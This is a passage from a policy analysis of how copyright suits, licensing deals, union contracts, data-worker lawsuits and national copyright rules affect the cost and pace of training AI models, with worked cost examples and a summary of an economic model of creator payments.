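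An order to delete a model trained on scraped text could affect a developer's operations outside Europe, because developers normally use the same weights everywhere. The developer would have to retrain the model for the whole world, build a separate one for Europe, or stop serving European customers and contest the regulator's power over its operations elsewhere. The last option would cost it European revenue, but it could keep the model.

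## What unions and workers can demand

Workers have less direct influence over training than regulators do, because contracts and employment law mostly apply to their employers. Writers and actors bargain with studios over AI, which could affect a developer's access to scripts and films. People who label data and rate a model's answers sue over pay and conditions, and a win could make post-training more expensive. Other workers want limits on what their employers can automate, which might reduce sales of AI products but would not restrict training.

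### Writers' and actors' contracts

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The actors' strike lasted 118 days, according to their union, SAG-AFTRA (2023). *Know Your Rights*, from the Writers Guild of America (WGA), lists the terms the writers won that year. A studio cannot give a writer a chatbot's screenplay and pay her only for a rewrite, because the contract treats her as the first writer. The studio must also tell her if any material it gives her came from AI, and it cannot require her to use ChatGPT. These terms reduce the savings a studio might expect from AI, but the studio can still use it.

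The 2023 WGA contract left the question of AI training open. According to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*, the contract stated that "each party is reserving all rights." The WGA kept the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is unlawful.

The next contract, which runs until May 2030, added a requirement that a company notify the union if it sells a license to train a public, commercial AI system on members' scripts (WGA, 2026). The union can then ask for a meeting about the license, including any payment, but it cannot block the license, and the clause does not require the company to pay writers. The requirement covers only licenses to a "non-affiliated third party," so Amazon MGM Studios could apparently license scripts to its parent company, Amazon, which develops its own AI models, without telling the union.

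Actors have more protection against *digital replicas*, which are computer-generated versions of a particular performer's voice or appearance. Under the 2023 contract, a producer could use a replica to dub a performance into another language without the actor's consent. The 2026 agreement requires consent for productions that start filming from July 2027, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers also cannot use a replica during a strike for work that the actor could have refused to do. A producer that licenses performances for AI training must notify the union, as under the writers' contract.

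The union and the studios disagreed more sharply over *synthetic performers*, AI-generated characters that look human but do not resemble any identifiable actor. SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose a fee equal to what a human actor would have earned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. People called it the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. The studios refused to consider it but agreed to use a synthetic performer in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value," which the contract does not define.

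Under SAG-AFTRA's deal, a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain with it. If they cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the lost wages. The union's chief negotiator expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers. Chuck Slavin, a background actor, told the Miami Herald that the deal "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers." Members ratified it with 91.4 percent in favor (Screen Daily, 2026).

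Video game performers struck for nearly a year before they approved their own agreement in July 2025. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a game company that generates new dialogue with a replica of an actor's voice has to pay for each line, defined as about ten words. The company needs the actor's written consent to a reasonably specific description of the use, and it usually cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires the actor. Within 90 days of the game's release, it also has to report how it used replicas.

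The advertising contracts contain the strictest rule on training, which requires companies to get a performer's consent before using the performer's data to train generative AI. SAG-AFTRA's *Board Approves Commercials Contracts* (2025) describes these contracts as the union's first to restrict the use of performers' work for this purpose.

### Why these contracts seldom bind AI developers

A union contract binds the employers that agree to it. The writers' contract covers film studios and television networks. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025) lists Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney among the companies that signed the video game agreement. A frontier developer that downloads scripts from the web is usually not a party to any of these contracts, so it cannot breach them.

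The unions could still influence a developer through the studios if the developer needed a license from them. It would need one only if training is not fair use, and it would then have to negotiate with whoever owns the copyright in a script, usually the studio rather than the writer. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven entertainment companies, including Disney and Netflix, demanding that they stop AI companies from taking writers' work. In October 2026 the WGA and SAG-AFTRA filed briefs supporting the news publishers against OpenAI, because a ruling for the publishers would also help the unions.

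Even if the unions could veto every license, they would withhold little text. If Hollywood has 100,000 scripts of 20,000 words each, they contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or one six-thousandth of a 15-trillion-token training set. A veto would matter much less to a company that wants a model to write software or do scientific research than to one that trains video generators, since studios own much of the world's professionally made film.

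### The Kenyan lawsuits

Data workers have a closer connection to AI developers, although a contractor often employs them. The best-known lawsuits come from Nairobi, where the contractor Sama employed people to review violent and abusive Facebook posts. These workers were content moderators, not mainly data labelers, but Sama also labeled AI training data for Meta. Both jobs raise the legal question of whether a technology company is responsible for workers its contractor hires.

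Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued in 2022, alleging poor conditions and that Sama had fired him for trying to form a union. Another 185 moderators sued in March 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that it was not their employer and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. In June 2023 a labor court judge ruled that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer," according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British group that supports the moderators. Foxglove described the ruling as probably the first of its kind in the world.

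The moderators have not yet won their case. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Meta could face trial in Kenya but rejected an order to keep paying the moderators in the meantime, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. In April 2026 allAfrica's *Kenya* reported that the labor court had ruled in the moderators' favor, but the order it described only required a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. The case was before the court again on 19 October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026).

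The moderators are asking for $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each. The total is slightly more than Anthropic's whole settlement with book authors. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators sued in August 2026 for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. That is 120 million shillings each, or a little under $1 million at 130 shillings to the dollar. A court could award far less than either group wants, but an award close to these sums would give developers a strong reason to protect workers from traumatic material or to stop hiring people to look at it.

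Data workers also risk losing their jobs while they wait for a ruling. Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in April 2026 after Meta ended a large contract (Associated Press, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*, 2026). The article does not say that the lawsuits led Meta to end the contract. But a developer can cancel a labeling contract and move the work abroad much more easily than it can move a data center, which weakens the workers' bargaining position.

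### What better pay would cost

Suppose the moderators win, and courts start to treat developers as the employers of their data labelers. The 1,108 workers in the Sama layoffs would work about 2.2 million hours a year if they were all full-time. If each cost $5 an hour before the ruling and $15 after it, the developer would pay an extra $22 million a year. These wages are invented, but the added cost is small under most plausible assumptions. Here it is about 2 percent of $1 billion, the low end of projected compute costs for a future training run. A developer with ten times as many labelers would pay an extra $222 million a year, a noticeable amount but probably not enough to delay a model.

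In the United States, the dispute is often over whether a data worker is an employee or an independent contractor. Contractors generally have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. A worker who shows that a labeling firm misclassified her as a contractor when she was legally an employee can claim the pay she missed.

A hypothetical rater earns $25 an hour for 20 hours of tasks a week and spends another 15 unpaid hours reading instructions and taking qualification tests. She makes $500 for 35 hours, or about $14.29 an hour, above the federal minimum wage but below California's. If the labeling firm had to pay her normal rate for every hour, her weekly pay would rise to $875. That 75 percent increase could ruin a firm with thin profits, but for the developer that buys the data, it would still be a modest cost compared with its spending on chips.

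### How far software can replace raters

A developer can also reduce its labor costs by using automatically scored tasks. Suppose an expert who earns $100 an hour spends ten hours writing a programming problem and the tests that check the answer. The developer pays her $1,000 and the model attempts the problem 10,000 times, so her work costs 10 cents per attempt. If she had to spend five minutes rating each attempt, her work would cost $8.33 per attempt. Doubling her pay would add 10 cents per attempt with automatic scoring and $8.33 with manual rating.

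Automatic scoring makes developers much less sensitive to wages, and higher wages give them more reason to use it. Developers still need people to write the problems and to judge work that software can't check. They can use another model to rate that work, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it is rating.

Doctors, lawyers and scientists are probably the hardest data workers to replace. They could slow some post-training if many of them refused to work, but they have other ways to earn a living and may have less reason to sue. Workers who do routine labeling often have stronger complaints about pay and conditions, but developers can replace them more easily.

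### Limits on automating jobs

In September 2026 California banned employers from firing workers based solely on an AI system's decision. An employer can comply by having a manager review the system's recommendation, so it may keep buying the same software. The SAG-AFTRA agreement goes further because a producer must justify using a synthetic performer instead of a human, whoever makes the decision. Both rules apply to companies that use AI and don't limit how developers train models.

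If such rules reduced sales, investors might put less money into training. But a narrow rule would have a tiny effect. Suppose a rule covers employers who provide 5 percent of a developer's revenue, and they cut their AI spending by a tenth. The developer loses 0.5 percent of its revenue. If its revenue is doubling every year, it makes up the loss in less than three days.

A broad rule against replacing workers with AI could matter much more than a narrow one. Investors fund expensive training runs partly because they expect AI to do a large share of the work that people do now. That expectation would look much less realistic if many countries prevented employers from replacing staff in the largest office occupations. Investment would not necessarily collapse, because developers could still sell AI as a tool for existing employees, and governments might pay for military uses.

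A researcher could measure a rule's effect by comparing AI spending by employers it covers with spending by similar employers elsewhere, before and after the rule begins. Economists have used this method to study how AI affects jobs. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites research which found that, after the release of ChatGPT, online job posts for work that is easy to automate, such as writing and coding, fell by 21 percent compared with posts for manual-intensive work.

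To show that a fall in AI spending had slowed development, a researcher would need to find developers that had canceled chip orders, postponed data centers or made training runs smaller, and show that weaker demand was the reason. Interest rates, chip shortages or a disappointing model could have the same effects. The evidence would be stronger if developers that sell mostly to the affected industries cut their plans while their competitors did not.

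### Work as an AI safety problem

Hazra and colleagues want AI safety researchers to treat the loss of work as a central concern. They argue that the field focuses too narrowly on misuse and existential risk, while AI weakens workers' bargaining power and concentrates wealth in a few companies. Besides sudden catastrophes such as an AI takeover, they describe an *accumulative* catastrophic risk, in which economic and social damage builds up until a society becomes unstable. People whose labor nobody needs may also lose much of their influence over institutions that used to depend on them.

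Hazra and colleagues see some logic in slowing AI down but doubt it would work globally, because development often moves elsewhere. They prefer to help people adapt through better unemployment insurance, retraining and a larger role for workers in AI policy. They also want developers to label AI-generated content and publish their training data.

On copyright, Hazra and colleagues recommend collective licensing, which would let a developer deal with one organization that represents many authors. Without it, a developer may find it cheaper to infringe and pay damages later. They also object to low one-time payments, such as the $2,500 per book that HarperCollins offered its authors, and propose royalties based on how much a work contributes to a model.

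The cited royalty system uses the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint profit. Suppose a model would earn $60 million if trained on publisher A's books alone, $40 million if trained on B's alone, $80 million if trained on both, and nothing if trained on neither. A's books add $60 million if the developer gets them first and $40 million if it already has B's, so A receives the average, $50 million. B's books add $40 million if they come first and $20 million if they come second, so B receives $30 million. The payments add up to $80 million, and each publisher gets less than its books would earn alone because the two catalogs partly replace each other.

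The exact calculation requires the value of a separate model trained on each possible combination of catalogs. Ten publishers produce 1,024 combinations, and twenty produce more than a million. A frontier developer could not train all of these models, so it would have to rely on estimates that publishers could dispute.

Hazra and colleagues answer the objection that AI safety should focus only on catastrophe by pointing to accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up to social collapse. This is plausible, but a 21 percent fall in some freelance job posts is weak evidence for it. Their remedies would also do little about more sudden dangers. One remedy, the open release of model weights, could even spread dangerous abilities and make royalties harder to collect, because anyone with the weights can run the model without reporting their usage.

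## Who can afford to comply

The leading developers have so far been able to absorb their payments to rightsholders and workers. The same payments could ruin a company one-fiftieth the size of these developers. Legal claims that only raise costs may therefore change which companies can build advanced models, even if they don't slow the companies that already do.

### Why legal costs favor large developers

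A *fixed cost* does not grow with a company's sales. A license to train on a newspaper's archive is mostly a fixed cost, because the developer needs the text only once, however many people use the model. Legal defense is similar, since a small defendant needs much the same lawyers, experts and document searches as a large one. Statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, so a startup that pirated half a million books could owe as much as the richest developer would for the same books.

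Suppose licenses, lawyers and settlements cost a developer $500 million in one year. A company that spends $50 billion a year would pay 1 percent of its budget, while a company that spends $1 billion would pay half. If the larger company has 100 million paying subscribers and the smaller one has 2 million, the larger would pay $5 per subscriber and the smaller $250. Spreading the payment over five years would reduce it to 0.2 percent of the larger company's annual spending and 10 percent of the smaller company's, which the smaller company might survive.

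The example overstates the role of the law in one respect, because a company with $1 billion would struggle to compete at the frontier anyway. A $500 million legal bill would add 50 percent to the price of entry if the compute for a future training run costs $1 billion, but only 5 percent if it costs $10 billion. As compute gets more expensive, the legal bill has less effect on who can reach the frontier. It matters more to companies and universities that train smaller models.

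A newcomer may also struggle to find out how much licenses will cost. The music generator Suno settled with Warner Music in late 2025 and licensed its catalog on secret terms. Happy Mag's *A private deal between Warner and Suno* (2026) explains that Universal and Sony, which are still suing Suno, want to see the agreement because it could help them prove that a market for training licenses exists. Suno has resisted, partly because the terms would reveal how it values its business. Other startups therefore have to negotiate without knowing what Suno paid. IPWatchdog's *AI and Copyright* adds that several owners often share the rights in a work, and that buyers may not know who they are. A large company can hire a department to find these owners.

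### What developers pay

News publishers have signed the best-documented licenses. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, has the largest license with a known price. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) reports that Meta can retrieve News Corp's new articles to answer users and can train on its archives. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* gives the price of that deal and of an earlier one between News Corp and OpenAI. BestMediaInfo's *Meta secures News Corp content in AI deal* gives the reported price of Amazon's deal with the New York Times. The prices of most other licenses are secret.

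| Rightsholder and developer | Date | Reported price | Length | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | At least three years | Answers and training |
| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Not public | Excerpts in products, and training |
| News Corp and OpenAI | 2024 | Over $250 million in total | Five years | Includes training |
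| People Inc. and Meta | December 2025 | Flat fee, amount secret | Several years | Unlimited access |
| Axios and OpenAI | January 2025 | Secret, but included money for four local newsrooms | Three years | Answers in ChatGPT |
| CNN and Google | October 2026 | Secret | Several years | Experimental AI features |
| BMG and Suno | August 2026 | Secret | Not public | Past and future training on music by artists who agree |

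Few of these deals seem to be exclusive. Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue, already had agreements with OpenAI and Amazon when it signed with Meta, according to Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Universal licenses music to both Spotify and Udio, a competitor of Suno. A new developer can therefore often buy the same material as its competitors if it has the money. Exclusive licenses would be a much harder barrier to overcome.

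Press Gazette's list of news deals had 17 entries for OpenAI by May 2026. Press Gazette also reports that OpenAI was offering news organizations $1 million to $5 million a year in 2024. If News Corp gets $50 million a year and each of the other 16 gets $5 million, OpenAI pays roughly $130 million a year. Argyle, Bradley and colleagues, in *AI Copyright Litigation v. Licensing*, put payments to the most prominent publishers at more than $10 million a year. If each of the 16 got $10 million, the total would be about $210 million.

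That higher total would be 21 percent of the compute cost of a $1 billion training run, about 2 percent of a $10 billion run, and less than half a percent of the example company's $50 billion budget. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, made a similar comparison in August 2025. TheWrap's *News Corp Profit Jumps 28%* reports that he asked companies spending tens of billions of dollars on chips and data centers to put at least tens of millions into content, roughly a thousandth as much.

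Much of this money pays for fresh articles that a chatbot can retrieve, not for training. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* notes that the announcement of OpenAI's 2025 deal with the Washington Post did not mention training. CNN would not say whether its agreement with Google includes training rights, according to TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*. A developer that wants its model to write software or do research, and plans no news product, could do without most of these licenses.

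### Developers that cannot pay

ROSS Intelligence, the startup that lost to Thomson Reuters over its legal search tool, closed its service in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued. It said the lawsuit had kept it from raising money. The appeals court ruled more than five years after the service closed, so even a victory would have come too late to save it.

Even with more money, ROSS might not have obtained a license, because Thomson Reuters refused to sell one to a competitor. Data owners that also build AI products have a reason to refuse smaller rivals a license, whatever they offer. But ROSS was making a search engine for lawyers, so its closure removed a competitor to Westlaw without slowing general-purpose AI.

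The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, fears that a broad ruling against AI training would do similar harm to open-source developers. In October 2026 it filed a brief supporting neither side in the New York litigation against OpenAI. The foundation argues that if training is not fair use, only the largest corporations, or the best-funded developers who can buy access to those corporations' models, will be able to pay for the content. Wikipedia's volunteers would then have fewer open tools to maintain its 67 million articles.

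The foundation also opposes giving AI companies a blanket right to use published work, because publishers might respond by putting more of it behind paywalls, which would leave volunteers with fewer sources. It therefore wants the court to treat training and retrieval differently. Training may be fair use if the resulting model is something new, but a chatbot that fetches and reproduces an article should follow the source's license. Wikipedia's license requires crediting the contributors and sharing any adaptation under the same terms.

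The foundation's prediction about the largest firms is plausible, though it depends on how much licensed text a useful model needs. The openly licensed collections described earlier are already enough to train respectable small models, and developers who use them would not have to pay anyone. A ruling against training would hurt these developers less than those who scrape the ordinary web. But open projects would still find it harder to catch up with the frontier, because only their richest competitors could pay to add the contested text.

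In *Some Rough Notes on AI Policy*, Gyges thinks the lawsuits already have this effect. Gyges says they slightly inconvenience large companies until those companies make their data legal, for example by scanning purchased books, but do real harm to smaller companies and academics. Gyges proposes *mechanical licensing*, which lets a musician record a cover of a published song by paying a set royalty, without asking permission. Under such a system, Thomson Reuters could not have refused ROSS a license. But a flat royalty per work would still be a fixed cost.

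### How the bill could fall on the largest developers

Supporters of licensing can reply that the biggest companies attract the most claims. Press Gazette counts about a dozen cases from news publishers against OpenAI and around six against Perplexity, a much smaller AI search company. A plaintiff who wants money has little reason to sue a university. Smaller companies still get sued, though. News Corp has signed deals with Meta and OpenAI while suing Perplexity and Brave, another small search company, under what Thomson calls a "woo or sue strategy," according to Dubbo Photo News' *'Kleptomaniacs': media empire vows to slay AI thieves*. CNN also sued Perplexity after the two failed to agree on a license.

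Suno shows that a company well below the size of a frontier developer can comply. It has more than two million paying subscribers and recently raised over $400 million, according to MusicRadar's *AI's ties to major labels deepen as Suno strikes licensing deal*. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that Suno released its first models built with licensed music in September 2026, and that its chief product officer said it would retire the older ones. Copyright pressure changed Suno's models more than the book settlement changed Anthropic's. But paying some rightsholders did not end Suno's legal costs, because Sony and Universal filed another suit within days of the release, alleging that the latest model still infringes.

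License fees could also rise with a company's revenue. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which represents over 3,000 publishers. Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee linked to revenue from its AI search engine. The collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, says linking the fee to revenue lets new companies enter the market, because they pay little until they start to earn.

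Suppose the fee is 5 percent of revenue. If the $50 billion company earns $40 billion, it pays $2 billion, or 4 percent of its spending. If the $1 billion company earns $200 million, it pays $10 million, or 1 percent. The larger company now bears the heavier burden, the reverse of the $500 million example.

Such a fee could slow the leaders too if the percentage were high enough. Mather Economics, which analyzes the publishing business, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. On the $65 billion of annualized revenue reported for Anthropic in July, that would be about $10 billion to $23 billion a year, enough to compete with training for funds. No frontier developer has agreed to anything like this. If courts keep finding that training is fair use, none will have to, though they may still pay for retrieval.

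Lawmakers could exempt research and open projects from licensing, but a large company could then fund a nonprofit to assemble a dataset or train a model on its behalf. An exemption for every developer that publishes its weights would also cover rich companies with very capable models. A limit based on revenue or training compute would be harder to exploit and would keep the cost of licensing on the developers whose models are most likely to be dangerous.

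The strongest argument for licensing is that it pays people whose work made the models possible. Publishers have begun to receive this money. People Inc., which owns People magazine, reported $52.7 million of licensing and other revenue for the third quarter of 2026, with Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. How much reaches individual creators is less clear. The musicians' union sued Universal and Warner in June, alleging that the labels licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the musicians who played on them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why some musicians aren't happy about labels signing AI deals with platforms* (2026). Smaller publishers can also miss out. An expert interviewed by the Reuters Institute said OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest.

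### What a dominant buyer pays creators

Economists have a reason to expect low payments even where the law clearly requires a license. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, model a market with many creators and a single AI firm. The firm wants to estimate X, the best answer to a user's question, from what the creators produce. Creator i's work is a noisy signal of that answer:

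s_i = X + ε_i + β_i η

Here ε_i is the creator's own error, which shrinks with her effort, h_i. The term η is a trend or bias that creators share, and β_i measures how closely this creator follows it. A historian who works from unread archives has a β near zero, while one who repeats the standard account has a high β.

The firm first offers each creator a price p_i per unit of effort. Effort h_i costs the creator (c/2)h_i², so each extra unit costs more than the last, and she maximizes her payoff by choosing h_i = p_i/c. The firm's revenue equals the precision of its estimate, K(h), so its profit after paying the creators is K(h) − cΣh_i². A planner who cared equally about the firm and the creators would maximize K(h) − (c/2)Σh_i², counting only the cost of effort because payments are transfers between them. The firm's payments are twice that cost, so it buys too little effort.

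If a historian with β = 0 earns the firm $100 per unit of effort and c is $10, the planner would have her do 10 units, where one more unit would cost her as much as it earned. That would produce $1,000 of revenue at a cost of $500, for a gain of $500. The firm does better by offering her $50 per unit. She then does 5 units, the firm makes $250, and she is $125 better off. The total gain is $375, so a quarter of the possible gain is lost.

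Effort falls less among creators who resemble one another. In a very large market of identical, conventional creators, each does about 79 percent of the ideal amount, compared with 50 percent for the original historian. Because conventional creators' work overlaps, the planner would ask for little from each of them, and the firm saves little by cutting that effort further. Dai and colleagues call this gap the *originality penalty*, meaning that original creators' effort falls further below the ideal, not that the firm pays them a lower price.

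In a version of the model that runs over time, the penalty can hurt the AI. As the AI gets better, conventional creators rely on it more, their work becomes more alike, and the firm is willing to pay less for it. If the firm pays everyone the same price, original creators may leave, and no amount of conventional work can then raise the AI's precision above a certain ceiling. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would stay if the firm could pay them more. Real developers partly do this. They pay News Corp far more than they offer most publishers, and they hire experts to write difficult problems.

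Free use of all content does even worse in the model, because creators who receive nothing from the firm make no effort. That result follows from the assumption that the firm is their only source of income, which is false for authors who sell books and for Wikipedia's nearly 250,000 volunteers.

Dai and colleagues favor an intermediary that bargains for all creators together. It uses a *two-part tariff*, which combines a price per unit with a fixed sum. In the example, the intermediary would pay the historian the full $100 per unit, so she would do 10 units. The firm would owe $1,000, which is everything her work earns, and would have no reason to take part. A fixed sum of $250 therefore goes back to the firm, if the two sides bargain equally well, have no better alternative and can run the intermediary for free. The firm makes $250, as before, and the historian's gain doubles to $250.

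The Internet Licensing Collective is a step toward such an intermediary, but the one in the model knows how original each creator is and can verify her effort, which no real organization can do. A real intermediary would probably need an exemption from antitrust law, since it would let competing sellers set a price together. It would also struggle to price work produced mainly for AI training, because that work would have no ordinary readers whose spending could guide the price.

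The model has only one AI firm from the start, so it does not test whether legal costs drive competitors out. It suggests that if they did, the remaining developers could offer creators less because fewer firms would be bidding for their work. The legal claims might then reduce the license fees that many claimants want.

### Whether fewer developers would move more slowly

Some people who worry about catastrophe might welcome a smaller industry, because a developer with few competitors can spend longer testing a model without losing its lead. Suppose each rival has a 10 percent chance of releasing a better model during a three-month delay. The chance that at least one does so is about 65 percent with ten rivals (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about 27 percent with three.

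That result assumes that the surviving rivals are no stronger than before. If the three survivors take on the engineers, chips and customers of the seven that closed, each might have a 30 percent chance of releasing a better model. The chance that at least one does is then about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³), and the developer is under as much pressure as it was with ten rivals. Legal costs are also most likely to eliminate companies far behind the frontier, which already put little pressure on the leaders.

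Even if only two firms remained, they might still be impatient. Dai and colleagues note that when customers find it hard to switch, early sales lock them in, so two competing AI firms care too much about near-term profit. A fixed legal bill also gives a developer no reason to slow down, because after paying for a license it recovers the money by selling more.

The better argument for having fewer developers is that they would be easier to regulate. An agency with 20 inspectors could assign five to each of four developers but only one to each of 20, and four companies could agree on a common safety standard more easily than 20 could. But each of the four would have more money for lobbying and more control over how people use AI. A government that came to depend on one of them for defense or public services might hesitate to order it to stop training, even if inspectors found something dangerous.

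## Whether training moves to other countries or developers

Copyright law is national, so a developer barred from training on certain works in one country can look for another country that allows it. Even if no developer relocates its training, a rival not covered by the rule could take the lead in capability. Frontier developers do not appear to have moved their training to escape copyright or privacy law. It is harder to tell whether a strict rule would cause a rival to take the lead, because that depends on how far behind the rival is and how much it learns from the leader.

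### The rules a developer can choose between

EU law permits copying for automated analysis under a *text-and-data-mining exception*. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets companies use the exception for commercial purposes if they have lawful access to the work and its owner has not opted out. For online material, the opt-out must normally be in a form that software can read.

In the EU, Alder Press, an invented publisher, could reserve its rights, and a developer could not then train on its books just because it had bought copies. US publishers have no right to block training this way if courts follow Judge Alsup.

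Japan is more generous to developers. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use a work for a purpose other than *enjoying* the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Reading a novel counts as enjoyment in this sense, but using a program to analyze which words tend to follow which does not. Copyright owners cannot opt out. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner, as it might if a developer copied a database that the owner sells for data analysis. Japan's culture agency also said in 2024 that training a model in order to reproduce the creative expression of particular works may fall outside the exception.

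Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act lets developers, including companies, copy works for computational data analysis if they have lawful access to them, and it overrides contract terms that forbid this. Israel relies on fair use. Its Ministry of Justice concluded in 2022 that fair use covers most machine learning, except when a dataset is built from one author's work to compete with that author. The opinion does not bind courts.

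The UK has a much narrower exception, which covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an EU-style exception with an opt-out, and many musicians and writers campaigned against it. The government's March 2026 report on copyright and AI did not change the law.

China has no copyright exception specifically for AI training. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. Courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou have held AI services liable over images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The damages came to a few thousand dollars at most, and neither ruling stopped a developer from training.

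| Place | Commercial training without a license | Can the owner opt out? | Main limit or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Generally allowed, on the Advocate General's reading | Yes | The EU's highest court has not ruled |
| Japan | Allowed | No | Unreasonable harm to the owner |
| Singapore | Allowed | No | Lawful access |
| Israel | Mostly allowed, according to the ministry | No | Courts could disagree |
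| UK | No specific exception | Not needed, since the owner's permission is required | Applies only to copying in the UK |
| China | Unclear | No specific procedure | Few rulings on training itself |

### The European cases

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. A regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA at first instance in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, the court found unauthorized copies both in ChatGPT's answers and in the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, which had memorized the lyrics. The court held that storing the lyrics only as probability values did not exempt OpenAI from liability. It also rejected OpenAI's defense under the data-mining exception, which it read as covering temporary analysis but not lasting copies.

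The Munich dispute was about lyrics that the models could reproduce, which are a tiny part of their training data. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* (Wyczik, 2025) nevertheless criticizes the ruling for mistaking training for copying. A developer can reduce memorization by removing duplicates from its training data. It can also block lyrics in a chatbot's answers, but on the court's reasoning the copy in the weights would still infringe.

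The EU's Court of Justice received its first generative AI case, *Like Company v. Google*, in April 2025. Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, complains that Google's chatbot Gemini reused its articles. A Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice two questions about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

An advocate general advises the Court before it rules, and the Court usually follows the advice but does not have to. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, recommended on 3 November that the Court leave the training questions unanswered, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He addressed them anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. He thinks training involves copying the works but that the data-mining exception generally permits it.

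*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a developer relying on the exception may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protections. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid way to opt out. He thinks a statement in a website's terms of service might also work if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

If the Court adopts this view, robots.txt will have legal force in the EU that it lacks in the United States. Developers would probably lose little at first, judging by experiments by Fan and colleagues. They would lose more if many more owners opted out, especially owners of medical and scientific writing.

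Philipp Hacker reached a similar conclusion before the opinion came out, in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025). A developer has to copy an article, at least temporarily, to split it into tokens, and the directive's definition of data mining is broad enough to include training. Hacker thinks this is the right reading of the law but a bad result for authors, who receive nothing unless they negotiate a contract. He suggests the EU could require developers to get permission first, or charge them a levy and distribute the money to rightsholders. Requiring permission would give developers a much stronger reason to train outside the EU than a levy would, because a levy would only raise their costs, and the EU could charge it on products sold in Europe wherever the training took place.

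Szpunar spends much of his opinion on chatbots that retrieve articles to answer questions. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, these chatbots might infringe the publisher's right to control copying if they bypass a paywall or another technical barrier, or if they repeat so much of an article's wording that users no longer need to read the original. They can freely report the facts. The Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman writes that Google does not seem to have infringed in Like Company's example, although the Hungarian court has to make the final assessment.

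### Where the copying takes place

Courts usually apply the copyright law of the country where the copying happens. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* applies this principle to AI. A developer that does all its copying and training outside the EU does not break the EU's data-mining rules by selling the finished model in the EU.

This is why Getty Images dropped its main claim about training in its UK lawsuit against Stability AI, even though Stability is based in London. Getty also relied on a British rule against importing and distributing infringing copies, arguing that the model was one. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that the rule could apply to something intangible, such as a model, but rejected this claim because the model's weights did not store Getty's images.

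A company can keep its offices and researchers in one country and train on servers in another. It would have to download and prepare the works abroad too, because copies made at home could infringe even if the training happened elsewhere.

At a hearing in March 2026, Like Company told the Court of Justice that where a model is trained should not matter, because companies could otherwise avoid European law by moving their servers (Courthouse News, *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*). Google replied that Hungarian law could apply to an answer Gemini gives in Hungary but not to training done elsewhere.

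Suppose Google copies an article in Iowa during training and Gemini later repeats it to a reader in Budapest. In Google's view, US law applies to the copying and Hungarian law to Gemini's output. At the hearing, Szpunar suggested that a court might have to consider the whole sequence, from training to output, to decide where the damage occurred. A Hungarian court could then take the training into account, and a developer would gain much less by training abroad.

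Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, thinks it would be a serious mistake to judge a model's training and its output together. He has good reasons, since the training may have been lawful in the country where it happened, and a chatbot that retrieves an article from the web may not be using anything it learned from that article during training. His claim that a trained model contains no copies as such is less convincing, because a Munich court found copies of lyrics in OpenAI's models.

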